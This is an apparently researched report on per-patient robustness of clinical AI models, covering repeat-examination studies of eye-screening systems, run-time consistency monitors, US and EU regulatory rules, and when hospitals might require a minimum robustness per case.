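The results are good, but 24 patients are too few to establish how common mixed results are. One of the 24 got mixed results, so the true share of patients who would get them in ten examinations could be as high as 21%. If IDx-DR gave mixed results for one patient in 200, a random sample of 24 would have an 89% chance of including no such patient. The result also depends on how many of the 24 were close to the dividing line between mild and more serious disease, where a small change in the image is most likely to change the diagnosis.

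The same 240 examinations could have covered 120 patients twice each. For a patient with a 10% chance of an unusual result each time, ten examinations reveal the problem 65% of the time and two reveal it 18% of the time. Examining the larger group would still reveal more such patients, because it would contain five times as many. But two examinations can't distinguish a patient with a 10% chance of an unusual result from one with a 50% chance. One solution is to examine many patients twice, then do more examinations on those with mixed results.

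Agreement was lower in a larger study of EyeArt, a competing product that the FDA cleared in 2020. According to the file in Innolitics' *EyeArt*, the study included 62 patients at two clinics, with a separate result for each eye. At the first clinic, three operators each photographed both eyes of 31 patients twice. Of 180 pairs of results from the same operator, 169 (93.9%) matched. Nine pairs switched between positive and negative, and in two others EyeArt could not grade the first set of images but could grade the second.

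The nine switches could have come from nine patients or from as few as two, since each patient contributed up to six pairs. The overall agreement would be the same, but in the second case two patients would have had a serious problem.

Changing the operator who took the photograph added little or no detectable variation. Agreement between the three operators was 90.3%, lower than the agreement between pairs of results from one operator, but this figure requires three results to match instead of two. When three positive or negative results don't all match, two of the three possible pairs disagree. The 6.1% disagreement between pairs from one operator therefore predicts about 9.2% disagreement among three results, or 90.8% agreement, which is almost the same as the observed 90.3%.

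The counting rules also make it misleading to compare EyeArt's 90.3% with IDx-DR's 99.6%. The closest comparison is between matching pairs, at 93.9% for EyeArt and 99.1% for IDx-DR. IDx-DR still looks more consistent, but it gives one result per patient instead of one per eye, and the two studies had different patients and cameras.

Each study used a single camera model, so neither can show what would happen if a clinic used a different one. IDx-DR's instructions restrict it to the camera model used in the study.

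### Refusing poor images

A *quality gate* checks an image before the model gives a result, and rejects the image if it is too dark, blurred or incomplete. It is a simple form of deferral that clinics already use. According to the file from Innolitics, 96.1% of participants with an expert grading in the main trial of IDx-DR eventually got a result. About 65% needed one attempt, while 27% needed at least two retries. About 24% needed drops to widen their pupils.

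A patient whose test ends in a refusal may still have disease. Ten of the 38 participants with insufficient images (26%) had more than mild disease, close to the 24% among those who got a result. Under the instructions for IDx-DR, clinics should therefore repeat the test immediately or refer the patient to an eye specialist.

That advice is harder to follow where specialists are scarce. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google Health tested a similar system there. Nurses normally sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a reply. The system could in principle answer in less than ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses across eleven clinics. They found that clinics with limited resources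 could not always produce images of the quality the model required.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease and the extra appointments were unnecessary. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing the images.

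A gate can make a model's answers more reliable while making care worse for some patients. A patient who misses the repeat examination may go unscreened, which could do more harm than an uncertain result. Google's team considered training nurses to use their judgement in borderline cases and changing the model to cope better with imperfect images.

A larger Thai study, *real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used a gate and also had retina specialists check every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images. Because this figure combines several reasons for referral, it can't be compared with the share of images refused in the earlier clinics.

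Image-quality gates can also be unstable. Of ten sets of images from one patient, IDx-DR accepted five and rejected five. In the EyeArt study, six first sets were ungradable, but in two of those cases the same operator got a result on a second try. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on AI eye screening, calls it "implied but unproven" that a model judges image quality more objectively than busy staff.

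The main weakness of a quality gate is that it checks the image but not the stability of the decision. Lemay and colleagues found that repeats differed most near the boundaries between disease grades. A sharp photograph of a borderline retina will pass the gate even if the next photograph would lead to a different result.

### Monitoring a model in use

Hospitals rarely examine every patient twice, but a deployed model processes data from many similar patients. A *run-time monitor* compares each new case with past ones and raises an alarm when similar inputs have produced different outputs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such monitor, Clemont.

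1. Store every input together with the model's output.
2. When a new case arrives, find all past inputs within a fixed distance ε of it.
3. If any of them received an output that differs by more than a set tolerance, raise an alarm and show those cases to a human expert.

Patient A from the earlier risk-score example has a risk of 10.9% and gets the recommendation "treat". Suppose the monitor has stored another patient, 0.15 standard deviations away, with a risk of 9.5% and the recommendation "do not treat". With ε set at 0.2, the monitor raises an alarm when patient A arrives. The two patients' different recommendations also prove that A's robustness radius is at most 0.15. The actual radius is 0.10.

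The monitor never looks inside the model, so it works with networks that are far too large for formal verification. Finding similar past cases is the slow part. Clemont offers several ways to store them:

- A plain list, which the monitor searches by comparing the new case with every old one.
- A *k-d tree*, which repeatedly divides the space of inputs in two so that the search can skip distant regions.
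- A sorted index, which gives each case a single number and rules out cases whose numbers are too far apart.
- A *binary decision diagram*, a compact record of which small cells of the input space contain past cases. The monitor checks only the new case's cell and its neighbours, then measures exact distances where necessary.

The tree and the sorted index are slow to update, so the monitor keeps recent cases in a short plain list and rebuilds the index at intervals. The table shows average times and memory for the plain list, which was usually the fastest at these sizes without parallel computing.

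| Data | Cases | Numbers per case | Time per new case | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 48,800 | 15 | 0.7 ms | 250 MB |
| Small photographs | 20,000 | 3,100 | 3.7 ms | 2.2 GB |
| Large photographs | 10,000 | 150,500 | 260 ms | 64 GB |

These speeds would be fast enough for most hospitals, although large images could cause memory problems. Running time also grows with the number of stored cases. Gupta and colleagues tested the tool on up to 10.5 million physics records, but not on clinical data. In those tests, the decision diagram was fastest for records with few numbers and a large ε.

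Training the model for robustness reduced the monitor's alarms from 0.77% to 0.19% of inputs in a test on large photographs, some of them deliberately altered.

An alarm doesn't always mean the model has made a mistake. Patient A and the stored patient are different people with slightly different risks, and both recommendations may be right. As the number of stored patients grows, more pairs will fall close together on opposite sides of the decision threshold, so alarms will become more common even if the model stays the same. A hospital could reduce these alarms by comparing predicted risks instead of recommendations. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, risks of 10.9% and 9.5% would not raise an alarm.

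The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because the monitor can only compare a new case with those already in its records. The first patient with a rare disease may have no close neighbour there, in which case even a fragile prediction would raise no alarm. A new scanner could also make every image too different from the old ones to compare.

The choice of distance can also cause a monitor to miss changes in the model's answer. A monitor that compares pixels may not treat two X-rays of the same patient as similar if the patient has moved slightly. Gupta and colleagues therefore also used a separate network to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers that reflects its content. This allowed them to compare images with different pixels, but the alarm rate usually fell as they made the images blurrier or otherwise more corrupted. They suspect that heavily corrupted images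 had moved beyond ε, so the monitor no longer compared them with the originals, even when the model's answer had changed.

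## What regulations and standards require of individual cases

None of the main US and EU texts on medical AI requires a minimum level of robustness for each patient. A US regulation on glucose sensors comes closest because it prohibits two dangerous kinds of error, but only in readings from a clinical study.

### Three forms of acceptance rule

A regulator or hospital can write a pass mark in three ways:

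- An *average rule* limits a figure averaged over all cases, as the RISED pass marks do for flip rates.
- A *share rule* requires a stated percentage of cases to meet a limit.
- A *zero-failure rule* allows no case to fail in a stated way.

The two hospital models with an average flip rate of 2% show how much the form matters.

| Rule | Every patient flips in 2% of repeats | 20 of 1,000 patients flip in every repeat |
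|---|---|---|
| The average flip rate is below 5% | Pass | Pass |
| At least 95% of patients have a flip rate below 5% | Pass | Pass |
| At least 99% of patients have a flip rate below 5% | Pass | Fail |
| No patient has a flip rate above 50% | Pass | Fail |

A share rule detects the 20 fragile patients only if it tolerates fewer than 20 failures. A zero-failure rule detects even one such patient, but it needs a careful definition of failure. For example, both models would fail a rule that no patient's prediction may flip in ten repeats. The first would fail because the predictions for about 18% of its patients would flip at least once.

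### Glucose monitors: share rules and zero-failure rules together

An *integrated continuous glucose monitor* measures a person's glucose throughout the day and sends the readings to other devices, such as insulin pumps. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets *special controls* that a manufacturer must meet to keep its monitor out of the strictest class of medical device. The monitors need not use machine learning, but the same kinds of rule could apply to a clinical model.

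The manufacturer has to compare the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood samples collected at the same time. The table shows the main percentage requirements for adults. Each percentage is a minimum for the lower 95% confidence bound, so the share observed in the study has to be higher.

| Monitor reading | Readings close to the blood value | Readings not far from the blood value |
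|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Over the whole measuring range, the lower confidence bound on the percentage of readings within 20% of the blood value must exceed 87%. A larger study can meet these limits with a lower observed percentage. If the readings are independent, a manufacturer with 100 readings below 70 mg/dL needs at least 92 of them within 15 mg/dL of the blood value to exceed the 85% limit, while one with 1,000 readings needs about 870.

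The regulation adds two zero-failure rules. No matching blood value may be above 180 mg/dL when the monitor reads below 70, or below 70 when the monitor reads above 180. These errors could lead to the opposite of the right treatment. For example, an insulin pump that receives a reading of 200 may give more insulin to someone whose glucose is dangerously low at 60. A reading of 71 when the true value is 300 breaks neither rule, though it counts against the share rules.

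Some errors about the direction of change, however, are allowed. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies to the reverse error.

"No blood value" means none in the study. Suppose the study has 1,000 independent readings below 70 mg/dL and none corresponds to a blood value above 180. The true error rate for readings below 70 could still be as high as 0.3%. If a monitor gives a reading every five minutes and 4% of a user's readings are below 70, that rate would produce about one such error a month.

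A zero-failure rule also makes larger studies harder to pass. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the monitor has a 61% chance of passing with 500 low readings but only a 5% chance with 3,000. A manufacturer could improve its chances by collecting fewer readings, unless the rule sets a minimum. The regulation requires a study that represents the whole range of users and glucose levels, but it sets no minimum number of readings or people.

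The limits also apply to the share of readings, not the share of people. Suppose 100 people each contribute 100 readings, and every reading is 30% too high for ten of them and within 20% of the blood value for the rest. Then 90% of all readings are within 20%. If the analysis treats the 10,000 readings as independent, the lower bound is about 89.5% and the monitor passes, despite always being wrong for ten people. The bound falls to about 84% and the monitor fails if only the 100 people are treated as independent. The regulation does not specify which method to use.

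Two other conditions resemble robustness requirements more closely. The monitor must perform acceptably when substances that could interfere with it are present, such as foods, supplements and medicines. This condition covers perturbations but sets no numerical limit. The monitor also must not have gaps in its data that are long enough to stop a connected device from working as intended, so a manufacturer can't meet the accuracy limits by having the monitor withhold every doubtful reading. A rule for clinical models that can defer would need a similar condition.

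### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of product, so its robustness requirement is far more general. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples and other attacks.

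The article specifies no robustness metric, perturbation set or threshold. "Consistently" describes how well the system performs over its lifetime, so a model could keep the same accuracy for years while giving one patient different answers to the same question. The article also doesn't specify whether an "appropriate level" refers to the average patient or to every patient. It allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. Deferring unstable cases to a clinician could plausibly count as such a plan, but the article doesn't require it.

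The article does not set measurement methods itself. Instead, it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Harmonised standards* are supposed to provide most of the technical detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers.

### What the standards offer

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues described three parts in 2025. Part 1, an overview of assessment methods, was then the only robustness standard the EU had adopted. Part 2 covers formal methods, and a planned Part 3 was to cover adversarial attacks and changes in the data.

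Part 1 sorts the methods into three groups:

- *Statistical methods* measure how far performance falls on altered data compared with the original data.
- *Formal methods* give mathematical proofs under restrictive assumptions.
- *Empirical methods* rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

Only the formal methods can prove that a model's decision for one patient will stay the same under every change in a stated set. The statistical methods can miss changes in individual patients' decisions. In the brain-scan tests, for example, reversing the slices raised GPT-5.4's accuracy but changed its diagnosis for 13 patients.

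The series probably sets no minimum for either kind of result. Part 1 is a technical report, a type of ISO document that gives information but no requirements. Tamponi and colleagues mention no threshold in the other parts, and they repeat an earlier call for guidance on how to choose one. A developer could therefore use the series to decide how to measure a certified radius, but would still have to decide how large the radius should be.

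### Should each medical use have its own standard?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards can't settle which robustness test is right, because that depends on the use, the data and the model. They compare two studies of similar image networks that needed different tests. One network detected kidney cancer on tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack. The other detected signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on images from the United States.

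The comparison shows that researchers choose different tests for the two uses, but it is weaker evidence that the uses need different tests. The kidney network could also receive images from unfamiliar scanners, and someone could tamper with an X-ray. The kidney team also reported how often its attacks succeeded, but the tuberculosis team relied on the change in AUC, which doesn't show how many individual decisions changed. A standard could specify the right perturbations for each use and still miss patients whose predictions are fragile if it kept an average as its pass mark.

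The argument for specific standards is stronger for thresholds, because a sensible test for a blood pressure reading, such as a change of 5 mmHg, has no meaning for an X-ray. Tamponi and colleagues also point out that clinical decisions call for a lower tolerance because errors do more harm. They note that the Commission itself asked the standards bodies for specifications for particular uses where relevant, and at least for a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

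One objection is that writing a standard for every use would take too long. The European standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for the general standards alone. Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared terms and principles, adding standards for each field, and linking both to a repository of recommended tests that developers can help to update. The repository could change quickly, but developers' contributions would be for information only, so a company that relied on a newly contributed test would still have to convince an assessor that the test was good enough.

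### Medical devices after the 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. AI in regulated products, including medical devices, now has to meet them from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation gives the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay.

The amendment keeps medical devices under the AI Act's direct requirements. The Act lists product laws in two sections. Its requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products under Section A, alongside the product law, but mostly apply to products under Section B only once the product law incorporates them. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left the two medical device regulations in Section A. Article 15 will therefore apply to a diagnostic model if device law requires an outside body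 to assess it, and that assessment will also have to cover Article 15.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Article 15, where a product law in Section A gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. If it decided that the medical device regulations already protect patients well enough against unstable software, part of Article 15 might not apply to some clinical models.

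A company that lawfully puts a model on the market before 2 August 2028 can also keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the company significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For years after 2028, some hospitals could therefore be using models that nobody has assessed under Article 15.

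### FDA guidance and generative AI

In January 2025, the US FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It covers applications to market a device and the device's management afterwards. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026 and that the FDA had made finalising it a priority for fiscal year 2027. Even final FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, so it can't create a compulsory minimum for each patient, though special controls like those for glucose monitors could.

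Generative AI makes consistency harder to test because the same question can produce different answers. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks for views on how to assess such devices. The paper is not draft guidance and sets no expectations for manufacturers. According to the trade publication DHInsights, the FDA also warns in the paper that test methods for software with fixed outputs may not suit these devices.

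Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the ten areas of testing in the FDA's paper. The area called robustness, reliability and reproducibility covers repeated runs, paraphrased questions, the order of inputs and long conversations. In studies of medical language models, these variations flip individual answers. Developers would set their acceptance criteria before testing, and riskier uses would need stronger evidence. The FDA's paper treats advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain as high-risk, even though the device only gives information.

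The form of those criteria would matter a great deal. Suppose a developer asks the device 500 questions about urgent symptoms, 20 times each, and collects 10,000 answers. For ten of the questions, the device tells a patient with signs of a heart attack to stay at home in all 20 runs. All its other answers are right.

| Possible criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 98% of answers are right | Pass |
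| At least 95% of questions get the same advice in all 20 runs | Pass |
| No answer tells a patient with signs of a heart attack to stay at home | Fail |

The device passes the consistency test because its dangerous answers never change. Even a device that met the zero-failure rule could still give dangerous answers to up to about 0.6% of the questions patients ask, assuming the 500 test questions are a random sample of them. The 20 runs do little to lower that figure because they repeat the same questions.

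Innolitics also notes that reviewers would count excessive caution as a failure. A device that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would make needless referrals, which the paper treats as a harm.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for device makers, strongly supports this. Monitoring can detect problems that no test before approval would foresee, such as an unannounced change by the company that supplies the underlying language model. But two of the proposed methods could miss unstable answers:

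- Clinicians would review a sample of real answers. Most patients ask a question once, so a reviewer would not see that a second run gives different advice unless someone resubmits the question.
- Developers would repeat the original tests after an update. If the old and new versions both get 2% of answers wrong but on different questions, the score stays at 98% while 4% of answers change between right and wrong.

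A developer could easily close both gaps by resubmitting a sample of real questions several times and comparing the old and new versions question by question.

RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports in its article *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. The AMA, the main US doctors' association, also called for risk-based oversight.

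*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports other comments, in which groups representing healthcare providers say developers should answer for the devices' safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them. This is convincing for repeated runs and paraphrases, which a developer can test thousands of times before selling the device, but less so for flips that depend on local conditions. A developer may not know a hospital's decision threshold, its scanners or how its staff phrase their questions, so the hospital would still have to run some of the tests itself.

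## When to require a minimum robustness for every case

A *per-case floor* is a minimum robustness that a patient's input must reach before the hospital uses the model's decision. With a floor of 0.2 standard deviations, the hospital would use the decision for patient B from the earlier risk-score example, whose radius is 1.50. Patient A's radius is only 0.10, so a clinician would take over the case or the measurements would be repeated. The main US and EU rules set no such minimum, so hospitals and developers have to decide when to require one.

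### The case for a floor

In an average, gains for some patients can cancel out a serious harm to another. In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) argue that this conflicts with medical ethics, which values each individual case. They describe a 23-year-old whose lungs failed after she took an antibiotic for acne. The hospital's early-warning system had learned mostly from lung failure caused by sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, and never raised an alert.

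This case is a good reason to look beyond averages, but requiring a minimum robustness might not have helped her. A model that has never learned to recognise a rare reaction may fail to flag it however much her measurements vary, and a stable answer meets the requirement even if it is wrong. The requirement protects patients whose answers are fragile, and they aren't necessarily the ones with rare diseases.

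A second argument is that doctors can't see which predictions are fragile. They can see that a blood pressure is borderline, but not that a slightly darker X-ray would have changed the model's diagnosis. The model's own score is not a reliable warning sign. In RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), researcher Sarah Verboom says that a predicted probability of cancer is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep networks tend to be overconfident.

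Clinicians don't reliably catch the errors either. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw a wrong prediction.

### The case against

Worst-case tests can be needlessly strict. Robey and colleagues argue that a model that must withstand every perturbation overcompensates for the few rare ones that cause most of the difficulty. Azhir and colleagues also worry that worst-case training could reduce performance on common conditions. A hospital can address this objection by defining minimum robustness as a limit on the probability that the decision changes, for example by requiring that at most 2.5% of repeat measurements change it. The choice between a worst-case and a probabilistic requirement matters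 much more for images than for a score based on two blood tests, because random changes rarely come close to the worst one when a model has many inputs.

Deferral can also delay care, as it did in Thailand when patients with rejected eye photographs had to travel to another clinic. But some deferrals, such as those for a second blood pressure reading, take only a minute, so the strength of this objection depends on what the hospital does with deferred patients.

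A third objection is that borderline patients will always exist, as the boundary argument proves, and that a flip may cost them little. A 10% treatment threshold makes sense if failing to treat someone who needs it is nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't. The net benefit of treating a patient with risk p is then

9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

This is 0.09 for patient A, whose risk is 10.9%, and 2.32 for patient B, whose risk is 33.2%. Wrongly withholding treatment therefore harms patient A only about 4% as much as it harms patient B.

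The objection is convincing for a well-calibrated risk score, but much less so for an image classifier. A network can place an obvious pneumonia close to its decision boundary, and if the prediction flipped, a patient who clearly needs treatment would not get it.

### When a floor reduces harm

A floor replaces a fragile answer with a deferral, so it helps only if deferral does less harm. Let e be the chance that a fragile answer is wrong, c the chance that a clinician catches the error, and d the chance of a wrong decision after deferral. If H is the harm of a wrong decision and W the harm of waiting, a floor reduces expected harm when

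e(1 − c)H > dH + W

Suppose 10% of the model's fragile answers are wrong, and clinicians who decide those cases alone are wrong 3% of the time. If nobody reviews the model's answers, a robustness floor that defers fragile cases to clinicians prevents seven wrong decisions per 100 deferred patients. If reviewers would catch 80% of the model's errors, only two per 100 would reach patients, so the floor adds one wrong decision per 100, even if the delay does no harm.

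Four conditions therefore favour a floor:

- A wrong decision does severe or irreversible harm, which makes H large compared with W.
- The system acts automatically, or its reviewers rarely catch errors, so c is small.
- Ordinary care plausibly produces changes large enough to flip the decision, which raises e.
- Deferred patients have a prompt and safe alternative, which keeps d and W small.

### Setting the floor from measurement error

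The reference change value (RCV), which laboratories already use to compare two results from one person, can supply the floor:

RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²) = 2.77 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the analytical variation, which comes from the instrument, and CV_I is the natural variation within a stable person, both as percentages of the average. The √2 accounts for variation in both results, and the 1.96 covers 95% of the differences. If CV_A is 2% and CV_I is 4.5%, the combined variation is 4.9% and the RCV is about 14%.

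Suppose a system halves a drug dose when creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, reaches 110 µmol/L. The table shows how often a second reading would cross that threshold even though the patient's kidneys hadn't changed.

| First reading | Radius | Chance that a second reading reaches 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 µmol/L | 15 µmol/L | 1% |
| 104 µmol/L | 6 µmol/L | 20% |
| 108 µmol/L | 2 µmol/L | 40% |

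Only the first patient's radius exceeds 14% of the reading. When the radius equals the reference change value (RCV), the chance of a flip is about 2.5%, because only changes towards the threshold can cause one. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* gives a multiplier of 1.65 instead of 1.96 for changes in one direction. Using 1.65 would lower the minimum radius to 11.5% of the reading and allow a 5% chance of a flip.

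Each laboratory test needs its own minimum robustness requirement. *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* (Ahmad Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues, 2026) reports reference change values of 14% to 16% for creatinine and 55% for triglycerides, a type of blood fat, calculated from 22 months of quality-control data from 29 Malaysian laboratories.

Estimates of natural variation also differ between studies. Thöni, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate*, combined 37 studies of creatinine. After removing outliers, they estimated within-person variation at 5.0% and predicted that a new study would probably find a value between 3.8% and 6.3%. With an analytical variation of 2%, that range gives floors from 12% to 18%.

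For a model with several inputs, we can calculate how much errors in them move the score. In patient A's model, independent errors of 0.1 standard deviations in both inputs give the log-odds a standard deviation of 0.1, so the floor is 2.77 × 0.1 = 0.277. If the two errors always rise and fall together, the floor must be 0.39.

### The cost in deferred patients

Suppose 10,000 patients use this model, and their log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 1. The weight vector has length 1, so each patient's radius is the distance between their log-odds and the threshold of −2.197. A floor of 0.2 defers everyone between −2.397 and −1.997, which corresponds to risks of 8.3% to 12.0%. Those limits lie 0.603 and 1.003 standard deviations above the mean, so the deferred share is

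Φ(1.003) − Φ(0.603) = 0.842 − 0.727 = 0.115

or about 1,150 patients. A floor of 0.5 defers about 2,850, with risks of 6.3% to 15.5%. The last column below shows how many of the remaining patients would get a different recommendation if the hospital measured them again, with the errors of 0.1 assumed above.

| Floor | Patients deferred | Share of "treat" recommendations deferred | Flips among the remaining patients |
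|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 330 |
| 0.2 | 1,150 | 25% | 30 |
| 0.277 | 1,590 | 34% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2,850 | 54% | Fewer than 1 |

The floor of 0.2 defers about four patients for every flip it avoids. Raising it to 0.5 defers another 1,700 patients to avoid about 30 more flips, and leaves the model deciding fewer than half of the cases it would have treated. A hospital that sets a high floor to be safe could therefore lose most of the model's usefulness for very little extra stability.

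### Who gets deferred

The same floor defers different shares of different groups. For groups whose log-odds have the same spread, a floor of 0.5 defers 38% of cases if the log-odds centre on the threshold and 9% if they centre on −4. Older patients could face more deferrals simply because more of them have risks near 10%.

Some patients' measurements also vary more. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* (Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro et al., 2026) reports weekly tests of 18 dialysis patients and 26 healthy volunteers over 12 weeks. Potassium varied by 6.8% within individual dialysis patients and 4.0% within individual volunteers. With the study's analytical variation included, the reference change values (RCVs) are about 21% and 15%. If the floor were based on healthy people, dialysis patients at that floor would have an 8% chance of a flip instead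 of 2.5%, but a floor based on their own variation would defer more of them.

The dialysis patients' median age was 78 and the volunteers' was 35, so dialysis may not explain the whole difference. The patients also varied too much for one figure to apply to all of them. Thöni and colleagues found no significant effect of kidney disease on creatinine variation, so a hospital would have to check each test separately.

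Deferral can also fail to help the worst-served group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that abstain when their confidence is low, including one that looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often drain this fluid with a tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients may be undiagnosed and untreated. As the model abstained more, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The model made many of its errors in that group with high confidence, so abstention didn't remove them.

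In the same study, abstention improved accuracy in every group when the models' accuracy was already similar across groups. Jones and colleagues tested confidence rather than robustness radius, so requiring a minimum radius might have different effects. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that fairness benchmarks for medical imaging leave out deferral and workload, so standard tests wouldn't reveal the problem. A hospital that sets a minimum should therefore track how many patients it defers in each group and what happens to them.

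### Do deferred patients fare better?

*Selective prediction* means that a model withholds the answers it is least sure of. Studies usually report how much more accurate the remaining answers are. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), accuracy was 71.5% on all cases and 84.4% on those that remained after the model deferred 27.7% of them. The model would have been wrong on about 860 of the 1,385 deferred cases and right on about 520. The study does not show whether clinicians would do better on the deferred cases, because its scenario for their review is hypothetical. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* also simulated the clinicians' decisions.

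Jabbour and colleagues tested real clinicians, but on written cases. The 259 participants treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI, then six with it. About half, chosen at random, saw every prediction. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of predictions likely to mislead them. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

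| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the predictions were withheld, clinicians no longer overtreated more than they did without AI, but they still missed significantly more needed treatments. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a hint that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions for which they could still see a prediction. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

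These results may be too favourable to a robustness floor. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A floor would be applied without knowing the diagnosis, so it would also withhold many correct predictions. However, the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions but not others, and a floor that deferred the whole case might not mislead them in the same way.

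Breast screening provides more encouraging evidence from routine care. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. The AI marked 57% of examinations as normal and alerted radiologists if they dismissed one it had rated highly suspicious. It left uncertain examinations unclassified for the radiologists to judge. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. They spent a median of 30 seconds on unclassified examinations and 16 seconds on those marked normal, so the AI may have directed their attention to harder cases.

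However, the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the warnings alone led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The study therefore can't establish that women with uncertain results did better because the AI left them to a radiologist.

### A dosing controller, a triage alert and a reading aid

An automatic dosing controller meets the first three conditions. An overdose can cause lasting damage before the next blood test, nobody reviews each dose, and every laboratory reading contains some error. Whether it meets the fourth condition depends on the fallback. Stopping an antibiotic isn't safe, so the controller should switch to a dose that is safe for every plausible drug level, or call a pharmacist if there is no such dose.

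A controller that adjusts doses smoothly has no single decision that an error could flip, so its minimum robustness requirement should be that the dose stays safe for every true drug level consistent with the reading. Only the error in that one reading matters, because the right dose depends on the current drug level rather than the patient's long-term average. With an analytical variation of 2%, the margin is 1.96 × 2%, or about 4%, instead of the 14% reference change value (RCV). Formal verification can check this requirement in advance, so the check needn't delay any dose.

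A triage alert is different because suppressing it can delay urgent care. Azhir and colleagues accept that emergency triage must process many typical patients quickly. An unnecessary alert may take up a few minutes of a nurse's time, while a missed case of sepsis can be fatal. The hospital should therefore let fragile alerts through and apply the floor only when the model raises no alert. Patients whose "no alert" result is fragile would have their vital signs measured again. In the 10,000-patient example, applying a floor of 0.2 only to negative decisions would lead to about 620 repeat measurements instead of 1,150 deferrals.

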